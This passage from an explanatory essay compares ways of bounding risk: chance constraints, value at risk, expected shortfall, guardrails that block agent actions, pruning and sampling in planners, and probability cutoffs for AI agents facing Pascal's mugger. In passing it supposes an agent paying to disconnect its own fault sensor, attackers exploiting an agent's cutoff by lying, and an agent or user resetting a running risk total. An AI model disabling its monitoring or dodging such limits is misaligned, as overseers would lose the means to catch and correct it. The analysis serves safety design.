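Ho and colleagues limit expected damage instead of the probability of failure, but a chance constraint can have the same effect. In the earlier case of the machine with a fault sensor, ignoring the sensor carries a total risk of 1% a day. With a chance constraint of 1% a day and a reward for output alone, ignoring the sensor is the best plan, even though the risk after a fault report is 50%. The rover and the machine would both choose the safer action if they replanned after the bad reading, so their plans conflict with their later preferences, as a discounter's do.

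To fix this, Ho and colleagues propose applying the limit after every possible sequence of observations. The rover may still suffer more damage than expected, but it can't plan to exceed its limit after a bad reading. A designer then has to decide what the agent should do if bad luck leaves no option within the limit. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) has the robot choose the least risky option available, which is sensible but means the bound no longer holds.

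### How bad a failure is

A chance constraint treats all failures alike. Suppose one route has a 0.9% chance of killing a pedestrian and another has a 1.1% chance of scratching a parked car. If both count as collisions, a robot with a 1% bound must take the first route. Its designer could set separate bounds for deaths and scratches, but the robot would still ignore the difference between one death and a hundred.

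This is an old complaint. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance-constrained programming to stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner includes the cost of correcting a failure. An oil company would weigh the cost of storing more oil against the price of emergency deliveries, instead of picking an acceptable probability of running out. The article concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

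If a planner subtracts a set penalty from the reward for each failure, the designer won't know in advance how likely a failure will be. Tech Briefs describes a method from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that turns the chance constraint into a penalty and has the algorithm find the penalty's size. The penalty shows how much reward the planner would give up to avoid a failure, which depends on the task. The same collision will have a much larger penalty on a delivery where speed is very valuable than on one where it is worth little.

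### Value at risk

Banks use a closely related measure called value at risk. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount such that the chance of losing more is at most 5%. A limit on value at risk is therefore a chance constraint in which failure means losing more than a set amount. Since 1998, regulators have allowed large banks to use the measure when calculating how much capital they need to cover trading losses.

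Value at risk can make a safer portfolio look more dangerous. Suppose two bonds default independently, each with a 4% chance, and a default wipes out everything invested in that bond. For either bond alone, value at risk at the 95% level is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. If an investor splits $200 equally between the two, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so value at risk rises to $100. Putting all $200 into one bond would bring it back to zero.

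An investor who optimizes under such a limit can do worse in a crisis than one with no limit. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro worked out how an investor would maximize expected utility while keeping the probability of ending below some level of wealth to at most α. For example, the investor might start with $1 million and be allowed a 1% chance of finishing with less than $900,000.

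They found that this investor insures fully against moderately bad outcomes and leaves the worst ones uninsured, up to a total probability of exactly α. The worst outcomes are the most expensive to insure against, so leaving them uninsured saves the most money. Paying for insurance against moderate losses leaves the investor with less money in every other outcome, including the worst ones, so large losses are bigger than they would have been without the limit. If markets fall and the investor's wealth might finish below the required level, the investor may buy more shares than an unrestricted investor would, in the hope of a recovery.

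The investor in this model cares how large a loss is, because utility falls as wealth falls. The limit still makes the worst losses larger, because it gives the investor a reason to shift losses from moderately bad outcomes to terrible ones. A robot with a chance constraint could behave similarly if the most severe accidents were also the hardest to prevent. It would work to prevent the minor accidents and use its risk allowance on the severe ones.

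Connections between institutions can add to the problem. Belhaj, Bourlès and Deroïan (2025) modelled financial institutions that own shares in each other and each aim for a set probability of default. Closer connections led them to take more risk and increased their average losses in the worst cases.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, measures what value at risk leaves out. At the 95% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If VaR(u) is the loss that the investor exceeds with probability u, expected shortfall for a tail of probability α is

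ES = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(u) du from 0 to α

For a $100 bond with a 4% chance of default, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which the investor loses $100 and another 1% in which the investor loses nothing. The expected shortfall is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = $80. The table compares the two measures at the 95% level.

| Holding | Chance of any loss | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in one bond | 4% | $0 | $80 |
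| $200 in one bond | 4% | $0 | $160 |
| $100 in each of two bonds | 7.84% | $100 | $103 |

Expected shortfall correctly favours dividing the $200 between two bonds. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall at 97.5%. The change applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change matters when extreme losses are more common than that distribution implies.

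Basak and Shapiro propose a similar limit on the present value of expected losses below the required level of wealth. An investor with this limit insures partly against the worst outcomes, and so has more money in those outcomes than an unrestricted investor. Under reasonable assumptions, expected losses can be several times larger with a value-at-risk limit than with this one.

Robot planners can use expected shortfall too. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies it to the cost of each step, so the designer doesn't have to classify every state as safe or dangerous. Existing planners only need to calculate cost differently. But the method's error bounds grow in proportion to 1/α, so its guarantees weaken as the designer focuses on rarer events.

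Expected shortfall has no upper limit if losses have none, which can leave an agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugger. Suppose a mugger threatens a loss of 10^18 utils and the agent gives the threat a probability of 10^-16. An agent with a 5% chance constraint ignores the threat. The expected loss is 100 utils, and if nothing else can go wrong, the expected shortfall at the 95% level is 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 utils. An agent that had to keep expected shortfall below 1,000 utils would have to pay the mugger. A designer who wants the severity of failures to count must therefore bound the possible losses or find another way to dismiss the mugger.

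### Blocking an agent's harmful actions

A developer can also apply a bound from outside the agent. A separate system, often called a guardrail, estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, examines what such a system could guarantee when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

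The system starts with a set of theories, gives each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data come in. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm might hide a serious danger. If the true theory has a probability of 1% and predicts a 50% chance of harm, while all the others predict none, the average is 0.5%, and a guardrail with a 1% bound would allow the action.

Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest estimate of the probability of harm from any theory that is still plausible. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the updated probability of the true theory will never fall below δ times its prior probability. If the guardrail keeps every theory at or above that level, then with the same probability it will keep the true one, and the highest estimate will be at least the true probability of harm. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of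 1% and δ is 5%, the guardrail has to consider every theory with a probability of at least 1/2,000.

They also give a weaker bound that doesn't discard any theory. The guardrail multiplies each theory's estimate of harm by the theory's current probability, takes the highest result and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. With the same numbers, a theory with a one-in-a-million probability that predicts certain harm gives a bound of 0.2%. If that theory's probability were one in 1,000, the bound would be 200%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

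The guarantee requires that the set include the true theory from the start and that the designer know roughly how much prior probability that theory had. Neither assumption is easy to check for an agent that acts in the open world. A cautious designer could assume a very low prior, but the guardrail would then have to consider many more theories, any one of which could block an action by predicting harm. If the true theory's prior might be as low as one in a trillion, the guardrail would have to keep theories with a probability of one in 20 trillion.

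This is a probability cutoff on theories, much like Kaczmarek's, and it requires the same choice. If the cutoff is well above 10^-16, the guardrail can discard the theory that the mugger has magic powers. If it is lower, the theory stays in the set, and the guardrail would block the agent from refusing, because the theory predicts that refusing is certain to cause harm.

A bound on the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk, since small risks add up over many actions. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) applies a similar test to a whole plan over a limited number of steps. A plan passes if its probability of failure stays below the bound under every model that is plausible given the data. The planner chooses the passing plan with the highest worst-case probability of success, or the least risky plan if none passes.

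A guardrail that can only block actions doesn't have that option. It needs a default that is safe under every plausible theory, but doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice for an agent that is already flying an aircraft or treating a patient.

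## Pruning unlikely branches in planning algorithms

Planning algorithms often prune unlikely branches, leaving them out of the computation because considering every possibility would take too long. Pruning has a different purpose from a probability cutoff. A pruning planner approximates the plan with the highest expected reward, and with unlimited computing time it would keep every branch. An agent with a cutoff would ignore small probabilities even then.

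An agent's possible futures form a tree, in which the agent takes an action, makes one of several observations, and repeats. With A actions, Z observations and D steps, the tree has about A^D × Z^D endpoints. Three actions, ten observations and ten steps give 30^10, or about 590 trillion. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that samples a fixed number of futures, K, and keeps only the observations that occur in them. This reduces the tree to at most about A^D × K endpoints, or 30 million in the same example with 500 samples.

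### Planning for the most likely outcome

A planner can save even more time by considering only what will probably happen. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a planner that does this in three steps:

1. Keep only the most likely outcome of each action.
2. Find a route to the goal with a fast planner designed for predictable worlds.
3. Follow the route until something unexpected happens, then plan again from there.

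FF-Replan won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, although most of its rivals used more sophisticated methods. A later version kept every outcome but ignored the probabilities, as if the agent could choose which outcome it got. When Yoon and colleagues tested this version on the nine problem types from the 2006 competition, it did better than every official entrant on five and no worse than second on the rest.

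The method works well when surprises are harmless. A robot that drops a block can pick it up again. But on the 2004 problems where a mistake could be permanent, such as stacking blocks that might explode, both versions failed in most trials. (The other planners did no better with the exploding blocks, and never completed the task.)

Thiébaux and Little (2008) give a simpler example in *Climber*. Someone is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen down. They can call for help and use the ladder, which is safe, or climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The original FF-Replan ignores the possible fall because it is the less likely outcome, and chooses to climb because that takes one step instead of two, even though replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

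Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when this kind of simplification loses crucial information. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their conditions. There must be more than one path to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which path it takes, and there must be a dead end that the agent can make less likely while keeping some chance of reaching the goal.

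A better simplification solves the climber's problem. The planner treats each outcome as a separate action with a cost of −ln(p), where p is the outcome's probability, and looks for the route with the lowest total cost. Climbing down unaided has a cost of −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.51, while calling for help and using the ladder has a cost of 0 because both steps are certain to work. But this method still leads to bad choices in many other problems.

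### Allowing a few surprises

A planner can also limit the number of surprises it considers. *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) divides each action's outcomes into primary outcomes and exceptions. The planner uses the full probabilities until k exceptions have occurred in an imagined future. After that, it drops further exceptions and rescales the remaining probabilities, as in naive discounting. If the agent meets k exceptions while acting, it makes a new plan that again allows for k exceptions.

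Pineda and Zilberstein tested this on a simulated racing car that sometimes slips or accelerates in the wrong direction. The table shows their results for one course, with one primary outcome per action.

| Exceptions allowed | Extra moves compared with the best plan | Planning time compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 48% |

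Allowing a single exception removed most of the error and added very little planning time. Allowing more isn't always worthwhile. On another course, a planner that allowed three exceptions took longer than one that used the full model.

Their results also qualify Little and Thiébaux's criticism of replanning. In one of Little and Thiébaux's test problems, a car crosses a triangular network of roads. Any move can cause a flat tyre, and only some locations have a spare. A planner that assumed the car would never get a flat tyre reached the goal in 44 of 500 trials. A planner that assumed every move would cause a flat tyre reached it in 478 and ran out of time in the other 22. Considering one outcome per action was therefore enough in this problem, provided the planner considered the right outcome.

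Probability was a poor guide to which outcome a planner should keep. Pineda and Zilberstein expect that always assuming the worst outcome would also do badly on the racetrack. Keeping only the most likely outcome can even remove the only way to reach the goal. In a travel problem, some actions had as little as a 1/25 chance of finishing at each attempt. An agent that kept trying would more likely than not finish within 17 attempts, but a planner that kept only the most likely outcome treated every attempt as a failure and found no route to the goal.

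Pineda and Zilberstein instead tried every possible choice of primary outcomes on a small version of each problem, simulated the results with the true probabilities, and used the best choice on larger versions. So the simulations used to choose which outcomes to ignore have to include the dangerous ones.

On the exploding blocks problems, even with the best choice, the planner succeeded at least once on only three of the ten when no exceptions were allowed. With three exceptions allowed, it succeeded in 252 of 500 attempts, compared with 187 for the original FF-Replan and 200 for the later version. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) adds that reduced models typically use the same rule for selecting outcomes everywhere, so they can't keep more detail only where a mistake would be serious.

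### How much pruning can cost

If rewards are bounded, a designer can calculate the most that pruning could change a plan's value. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy for H steps and receives a reward between 0 and R at each step. Suppose also that at each step, the planner drops branches with a total probability of at most δ and rescales the rest. This changes the step's distribution by at most δ in total variation, meaning no event's probability changes by more than δ.

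Now imagine running the true model and the pruned model side by side, matched so that they take the same branch as often as possible. They separate with a probability of at most δ at each transition. The reward at step i comes after i − 1 transitions, so the probability that the two runs have separated by then is at most (i − 1) × δ. If they have, their rewards at that step differ by at most R. Adding up the steps gives

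change in value ≤ δ × R × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = δ × R × H(H − 1)/2

With δ = 0.000001, H = 100 and R = 1, the value changes by at most 0.00495. The true change can come very close to this limit, for example if the dropped branch is a breakdown that ends all later rewards.

A planner that uses the pruned model to choose a policy can lose up to twice as much, because it may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one. In this example, that is at most about 0.01 out of a possible total reward of 100.

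The bound depends on the total probability dropped at each step. Limiting the probability of each dropped branch isn't enough, because a planner could still drop every branch, as in Pruss's game with 100,000 equally likely prizes.

If R is one billion instead of 1, the bound rises to about five million. An agent choosing between plans that normally differ by a few units then has no guarantee that pruning will leave its choice unchanged. In Bostrom's mugger example, dropping the branch where the mugger keeps his promise removes the whole expected gain of 100 utils.

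A designer can also use the formula to decide how much to prune. If no reward exceeds one million, the planner can drop a total probability of at most about two in a trillion at each step to keep the change in value below 0.01 over 100 steps. Unlike a fixed cutoff, this limit shrinks as the largest possible reward grows.

Pruning is safe when the stakes are bounded and the dropped probability is small enough relative to that bound. Bounded utility also limits how much a tiny probability can add to a plan's value, so extreme long shots do the least harm in these cases. If utility is unbounded, a branch's low probability alone does not show that dropping it is harmless.

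### Events that no sample contains

A planner that relies on random samples can ignore rare events even without an explicit cutoff, because its samples may not include them. The probability that an event of probability p is absent from n independent samples is (1 − p)^n.

| Probability of the event | Chance of no occurrence in 500 samples | Chance of no occurrence in 50,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
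| 1/100 | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 1/1,000 | 61% | Almost zero |
| 1/10,000 | 95% | 0.7% |
| One in a million | 99.95% | 95% |

Ye and colleagues found that 500 samples can work well even for some very large problems. With 500 samples, a planner has an even chance of missing an event whose probability is about 1/722, which is nearly 14 times Buffon's cutoff. That probability depends on how many samples the planner has time to draw, so moving an agent to a slower computer could make it ignore more probable risks.

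Unlike a cutoff, sampling sometimes makes a planner overestimate the probability of an unlikely event. If an event with a probability of 1/10,000 occurs once in 500 samples, the planner treats its probability as 1/500, which is 20 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a robot facing the same danger repeatedly would ignore it about 19 times out of 20 and overestimate its probability the rest of the time.

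Sampling also gives an agent some accidental protection against Pascal's mugger. If a planner drew 500 samples a second and assigned a probability of 10^-16 to the mugger keeping his promise, it would sample that outcome about once every 630,000 years on average. In every other sample, the agent would lose its wallet and get nothing in return. The planner would be just as likely to miss a real catastrophe of the same probability.

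A planner can get more from the same computing time by reusing old samples. In *Previous Knowledge Utilization in Online Anytime Belief Space Planning*, Novitsky, Barenboim and Indelman (2025) note that most planners for continuous spaces discard what they computed in earlier planning sessions, and propose a way to reuse it. If a planner could combine the samples from ten sessions of 500 samples each, its chance of missing a 1/1,000 event would fall from 61% to 0.7%.

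Some planners choose where to sample according to the results so far. In Monte Carlo tree search, the planner runs many simulations and concentrates on actions that have done well, while still trying the others occasionally. A common version chooses the action with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of trials, nᵢ is the number for that action, and c determines how much the planner explores. Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, tested this rule on a choice between two options. With c set to a value that worked well when there were no disasters, the rule chose the better option only 60% of the time once each option had a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units. A higher c worked better there but did badly when there were no disasters.

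Kim and colleagues also tried a method called splitting, in which the planner makes extra copies of any simulation that gets close to a disaster. They simulated a drone that had lost its GPS signal and had to avoid other aircraft. Whenever a simulated flight came within 500 feet of another aircraft, and again at 200 feet, the planner ran two copies from that point and averaged their results. This raised the reward by 2% to 16%, depending on the search rule, and changed the computing time by no more than 10%.

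### Sampling rare events more often

A planner can deal with the problem more directly by using importance sampling, as testers of language models do, to draw rare but costly events more often and then correct for this. If p(s) is the true probability of a future s, q(s) is the probability of sampling it and f(s) is its total reward, the planner estimates a plan's value from n samples as

(1/n) × Σ f(s) × p(s)/q(s)

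Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, added importance sampling to the planner of Ye and colleagues. In one test, a tiger is behind the left door with a probability of 99% and behind the right door with a probability of 1%. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door without the tiger, and loses 10,000 if it opens the right door and the tiger is there. It can also listen for the tiger, giving up one point for a signal that is correct 85% of the time.

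Ordinary sampling puts the tiger behind the right door in 1% of samples. Luo and colleagues' planner put it there in 60% of its samples and counted each of those as 1/60 of a sample. It achieved near-optimal results with 32 samples, while the ordinary planner didn't match it even with 500.

Listening makes the dangerous case even harder to sample. After the agent hears the tiger on the left once, the chance that it is on the right falls to about 0.18%. Opening the right door would still lose about 8 points on average, but there is a 41% chance that none of 500 ordinary samples would include the tiger there, which would make the door look safe.

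With 500 samples, importance sampling raised the average score in this test from −2.20 to about 3.7. In a test where a robot searched for landmines, it raised the score from −11.09 to −3.45. It made little difference in a rock-collecting test that had no rare disasters.

The planner still has to know which events to sample more often. Luo and colleagues learned this by running 50,000 simulations of each task with the ordinary planner. If a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance in each simulation, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 50,000 included it. The method generalizes to some extent because it groups situations by features such as the distance to the nearest mine, but somebody has to choose those features. Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on the planner's error, but like the bound for pruning, it grows in proportion to the largest possible reward.

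Importance sampling can also remove the accidental protection against the mugger. In its standard form, the best sampling probability for each future is proportional to its true probability multiplied by the size of its reward. Suppose Pascal's other prospects are worth about 1 expected util. The mugger's promise contributes 100 expected utils, so about 99% of the samples would be futures in which the mugger kept his promise. After correcting for this oversampling, the planner would still value the offer at about 100 utils and hand over the wallet.

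## Cutoff rules designed for AI agents

Planning algorithms that ignore unlikely events mostly do so to save computing time. Two writers have instead designed cutoffs to protect AI agents from Pascal's mugger. Stuart Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* (2015) applies the cutoff once, to everything the agent will ever do. Razdan applies it to each hypothesis the agent considers, and bases the cutoff on the agent's reliability.

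### One choice for a whole lifetime

Armstrong's agent chooses between policies. A policy settles in advance what the agent will do after anything it might observe. The agent follows four steps:

1. Work out the probability distribution of total utility under each policy.
2. Clip the best and worst tails of each distribution at the cutoff, which Armstrong calls ε.
3. Calculate the expected value of each clipped distribution.
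4. Commit to the policy with the highest value.

The agent chooses a policy only once, so it never reaches a later decision where it could reverse itself. In the Independence Money Pump, it doesn't pay the half cent, because refusing both offers is one of its available policies and scores higher. Like any resolute agent, it may have to keep following its policy after a bad draw.

A cutoff applied to a whole lifetime also limits the total risk the agent ignores, but it gives the agent a reason to take risks up to that limit. Suppose the agent runs the earlier machine for three days with a cutoff of 2%. The machine earns $1 a day, its sensor reports a fault on 2% of days, and ignoring the sensor carries a 1% daily risk of disaster. Ignoring the sensor on all three days would bring the chance of disaster to 2.97%, which the agent would count. Ignoring it on only two days would bring the chance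 to 1.99%, which the agent would disregard. It values that policy at $2.96 and the policy of always obeying the sensor at $2.94, so it prefers to ignore the sensor for two days.

After choosing a policy, Armstrong's agent is not quite a standard expected utility maximizer with utility capped at the limits set by that policy, although he describes it that way in reply to a reader. Suppose the cutoff is 1%. Policy X gives a 1.1% chance of 100 utils and otherwise nothing, while policy Y gives a 0.9% chance of 100 utils and otherwise 1 util. The agent values X at 1.1 and Y at 1, so it commits to X, which sets the cap at 100. With that cap, Y is worth 1.89 and an expected utility maximizer would switch to it, so the agent stays with X only because it doesn't reconsider.

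This stability requires a lot of computation. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions and receives a yes-or-no signal between consecutive decisions. A policy has to cover 1,023 possible situations, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. An expected utility maximizer can work backwards and settle the situations one at a time. Armstrong's agent can't simply do the same, because whether it clips an outcome depends on what it would do in all the other situations. Armstrong accepts that no realistic agent could evaluate every policy.

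Before it acts, the agent must also assign a probability to every situation it might meet, including every offer anyone might make. Its policy contains no instructions for situations it failed to imagine.

### Choosing a cutoff for a subagent

Armstrong therefore considers a more realistic arrangement, in which the agent delegates its work to a subagent that applies a cutoff to each choice separately. The agent chooses only the subagent's cutoff. Armstrong shows that it may choose a lower cutoff than its own, a higher one or the same one, depending on the offers it expects, so it does not necessarily move towards abandoning the rule.

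His examples use coupons that cost almost nothing and have a small chance of yielding 1 util. In the table, the agent's own cutoff is 1%.

| World | What the subagent will meet | Chance of a payout if it buys everything | What the agent wants | Cutoff the subagent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | One coupon with a 0.75% chance | 0.75% | Buy nothing | 1% is fine |
| W3 | Two such coupons | 1.49% | Buy both | Below 0.75% |
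| W4 | A 50% chance of an offer of a 1.5% coupon | 0.75% | Buy nothing | 1.5% or higher |
| W6 | Either a 0.75% coupon or a 1.5% coupon that pays double, equally likely | 1.125% | Buy whichever comes | Below 0.75% |
| W7 | Either a 0.75% coupon or a 1.05% coupon that pays double, equally likely | 0.9% | Buy nothing | 1.05% or higher |

In W3, a subagent with a 1% cutoff would refuse both coupons, although together they have more than a 1% chance of paying. (The post says W2 needs the lower cutoff, apparently a slip for W3.) In W4, the agent thinks in advance that a payout has only a 0.75% chance. If the offer arrives, the subagent sees a 1.5% chance and wants to buy, so the agent has to raise the subagent's cutoff to stop it. W6 and W7 differ only in the chance that the better coupon pays, but that small difference determines whether the agent lowers or raises the subagent's cutoff.

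Sometimes no single cutoff makes the subagent choose as the agent wants. Suppose the subagent will meet the two coupons from W3, and there is also a 50% chance that someone will offer it a more expensive coupon, which gives a 1.5% chance of 100 utils for a tenth of a util. The agent wants the two cheap coupons but not the expensive one, because the overall chance of winning 100 utils from the expensive one is only 0.75%, so the agent counts that prize as about 1 util. The subagent needs a cutoff below 0.75% to buy the cheap coupons and one of at least 1.5% to refuse the expensive one, so the agent would have to give it detailed instructions instead of a number.

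An expected utility maximizer has much less trouble delegating. Armstrong's *Closest stable alternative preferences* (2015) calls it almost a theorem that such an agent is stable when it modifies itself or creates successors. Exceptions include cases where others care how the agent works internally or pressure it to change, and cases where the agent doesn't trust itself.

### Restarts, insurers and successors

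Armstrong also proves that irrelevant information doesn't disturb his agent. Suppose the agent is designing a successor that will learn the result of a stranger's coin toss before acting, and the result doesn't affect utility. If the agent's best policy depended on that toss, the agent could get the same distribution of outcomes by tossing its own coin instead. So an equally good policy ignores the stranger's coin, and the successor can follow it however that coin landed. The agent can therefore make its successor a copy of itself, except for how it breaks ties.

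Relevant information can lead a new copy of an agent to reverse the original's decision. In W4, a copy that starts up after the offer has arrived sees a 1.5% chance and buys the coupon, which the original had decided against. Developers often start a new instance of a model for each task. If each instance made its own single choice based on what it knew when it started, the original commitment would be lost. To keep that commitment, a new instance would have to inherit the original policy as well as the rule that produced it.

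One of Armstrong's readers suggests that the agent could get around its cutoff by creating an insurance company that buys improbable rewards from the subagents at a fair price. A subagent with a 1% cutoff assigns no value to a 0.5% chance of 100 utils, but it would buy that chance for 0.4 utils if the insurer would pay 0.5 for it. The reader concludes that the cutoff would in effect be zero.

That is true only of risks that average out. If the subagents find 1,000 independent chances, there is a 99.3% probability that at least one will pay off, so the agent already has good reason to collect them. If there is only one such chance, or if all of them depend on whether the same mugger has magic powers, the insurer will almost certainly lose its money. The agent ignores the small chance that it won't, so it has no reason to set up the insurer. Pooling lets short-sighted subagents do what the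 agent would have done anyway under its policy, but it doesn't remove the cutoff.

The same reader thinks the agent would benefit from creating a successor with half its cutoff, handing over its resources and shutting itself down. Another commenter replies that the successor would take risks that the original wouldn't. That seems right, since in W1 a successor with a 0.5% cutoff would buy the coupon, which would be a waste of money by the original's standards.

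### Screening out what is less likely than a malfunction

Under Razdan's rule, an agent disregards any hypothesis less probable than a failure of its own reasoning or perception, which might result from a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception. Designers could estimate the probability of such a failure from component failure rates, past errors and records of attempts to deceive the agent. Razdan suggests that it might be 10^-10 or less for a well-designed system, which is far above the 10^-16 chance that Bostrom's mugger will keep his promise.

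The justification for the cutoff is that evidence for a very improbable hypothesis could instead be a sign that the agent has malfunctioned. Razdan argues that if malfunction was more likely to begin with, "no amount of data" can make the hypothesis more probable than malfunction.

This is false as a general claim. Suppose a hypothesis H has a prior probability of 10^-12 and predicts a particular string of 20 digits. A malfunction has a prior probability of 10^-10 and makes every 20-digit string equally likely, so each has a probability of 10^-20. If the agent then sees the predicted string, the odds of H against malfunction are

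(10^-12 × 1) : (10^-10 × 10^-20) = 10^18 : 1

Malfunction was initially 100 times more likely than H but is now a quintillion times less likely. Even if the agent had initially been almost certain that it was working properly and the digits were random, H would now be about 100 million times more likely than that explanation.

Razdan's argument works if the alternative explains the evidence as well as H does. A liar who knows what H predicts can recite the right digits, so hearing them from him leaves the odds at 100 to 1 against H. This gives an agent good reason not to trust the mugger's testimony, but it doesn't justify ignoring independent evidence.

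An agent that permanently dismissed everything below the cutoff would also have trouble learning ordinary facts. If it needs a customer's 20-digit account number and has no information about it, it assigns each possible number a probability of 10^-20. It would have to rule out the correct number before reading it. The agent could avoid this by ignoring improbable hypotheses only when it makes choices, while continuing to update their probabilities. But then evidence can bring a hypothesis back above the cutoff, contrary to what Razdan claims.

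Tying the cutoff to reliability also makes an agent less careful the more often it fails. Razdan responds to the worry about grave but unlikely risks by arguing that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than cognitive failure, realistically estimated, and that separate safety analyses can handle the rest. That is plausible if the chance of failure is 10^-10. But if failure includes being deceived or misreading a situation, a current language model's chance of failure could easily be one in 1,000. With its cutoff set at that level, the model would ignore a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. Razdan also suggests adjusting the cutoff where deception is common. If that meant raising it, an attacker could make the agent ignore more real dangers by lying to it often.

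A very reliable agent has the opposite problem. Razdan proposes that several agents could decide together and then consider smaller probabilities, because a majority of them is much less likely to fail at once than a single agent is to fail. With three independent agents, each with a failure probability of 10^-10, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10^-20, well below the mugger's 10^-16. Each agent alone would refuse to pay the mugger, but the group would vote to pay him unless it also bounded its utility, which Razdan recommends but doesn't require.

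The rule also has two requirements that can conflict. Razdan adopts Nicholas Smith's condition that the cutoff must never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome, which prevents the agent from discarding everything. Razdan also requires the cutoff to be at least as high as the probability of cognitive failure. In a lottery with a trillion equally likely prizes, every outcome has a probability of 10^-12, so no cutoff can meet both requirements if the probability of cognitive failure is 10^-10.

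Razdan writes in the abstract that the framework "preserves dominance", but gives no proof in the paper. The rule as stated violates statewise dominance, because it gives the agent no reason to accept a free lottery ticket whose chance of winning is below the cutoff. Breaking ties by expected utility would turn the rule into lexical discounting, which also violates dominance.

### Per action, per task or per policy

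A designer could also apply the cutoff at an intermediate level, once for each task. The level can determine whether the agent considers a risk. Suppose each action has a one-in-two-million chance of causing a serious accident, each task takes 100 actions, and the agent will perform 1,000 tasks. If the agent applies Buffon's cutoff of 1/10,000 to each action, or to each task, where the risk is one in 20,000, it ignores the risk. It counts the risk only if it applies the cutoff to its whole policy, which has a 4.9% chance of causing at least one accident.

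| | Each action | Each task | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Easy, by repeating a small risk | Possible, by dividing a project into tasks | Hard, but the agent may use up its allowance of ignored risk |
| Learning | The agent responds to new evidence immediately | It may stick to a bad plan until the task ends | It may ignore a warning for life |
| Self-modification | It may want to bind its later choices | It may want a different cutoff for later tasks | It has no reason to change unless someone restarts it |
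| Computation | Cheap | Manageable for short tasks | Impossible except in very small problems |

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the website gwern.net, describes a simple way to exploit someone who applies a probability cutoff to each action separately. Your friend treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. You offer to roll a 20-sided die, paying him a penny on 1 to 19 and taking everything he owns on a 20. He regards each roll as a guaranteed profit and keeps playing, although he has a 64% chance of losing everything within 20 rolls. You can adapt the game to any lower cutoff by using a die with more sides. A friend who applied the cutoff to a whole evening's play would refuse, since even two rolls carry a 9.75% chance of losing everything.

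The essay also describes a mugger who asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once, so each promise can be smaller and easier to believe. An agent that finds large promises disproportionately hard to believe might refuse the single offer but accept all the small ones, even though the totals are the same.

An advantage of applying the cutoff to each action is that the agent responds to what it has just learned. It would stop the machine after a fault report, whereas Armstrong's agent may have decided at the start to ignore that report. But the per-action agent may also pay to have the sensor disconnected, so it learns well only if it can't interfere with its sources of information.

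At every level, the agent must estimate the probability that it compares with the cutoff. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that no procedure can calculate the chance that an arbitrary mugger will deliver. The mugger could be a robot running any program, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually do. A real agent would have to rely on a rough estimate or an upper limit.

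Applying the cutoff to each task as a whole looks like the most workable compromise. Planners with chance constraints already calculate the total risk of a plan, and the agent can use what it has learned when it starts a new task. But someone has to keep a running total of the risk across tasks, and the agent or its user must not be able to reset that total by declaring a new task.

### Changing the utility function instead

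The most fundamental objection from Armstrong's readers is that a designer who wants an agent to refuse long shots should give it a different utility function. With a cutoff of 1%, Armstrong's agent refuses to give up 1 util for a 0.5% chance of 400 utils, which has an expected value of 2 utils. The commenter who raised the objection argues that if this refusal is correct, the outcome can't be worth 400 utils. Either the designer distrusts the agent's probabilities or the utility function doesn't match what the designer values.

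Armstrong answers that some people sincerely believe in unbounded utility but still don't want anyone to be able to mug them. People have firm values about everyday events but only tentative ones about astronomical stakes. A principle such as treating similar beings alike leads naturally to unbounded utility. His rule lets an agent follow that principle until it reaches outcomes too improbable to count, so nobody has to pick a maximum utility in advance.

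A lower utility would explain the refusal in this one case, as the commenter says, but no fixed utility function would reproduce all of the agent's choices. For a large enough prize, the agent would give up 1,000 utils for a 1.1% chance but not even a thousandth of a util for a 0.9% chance. An expected utility maximizer that accepted the first deal would have to value the prize at more than 90,000 utils, so it would give up at least 800 utils for the 0.9% chance. Changing the utility function therefore produces a different agent that lacks this sudden jump.

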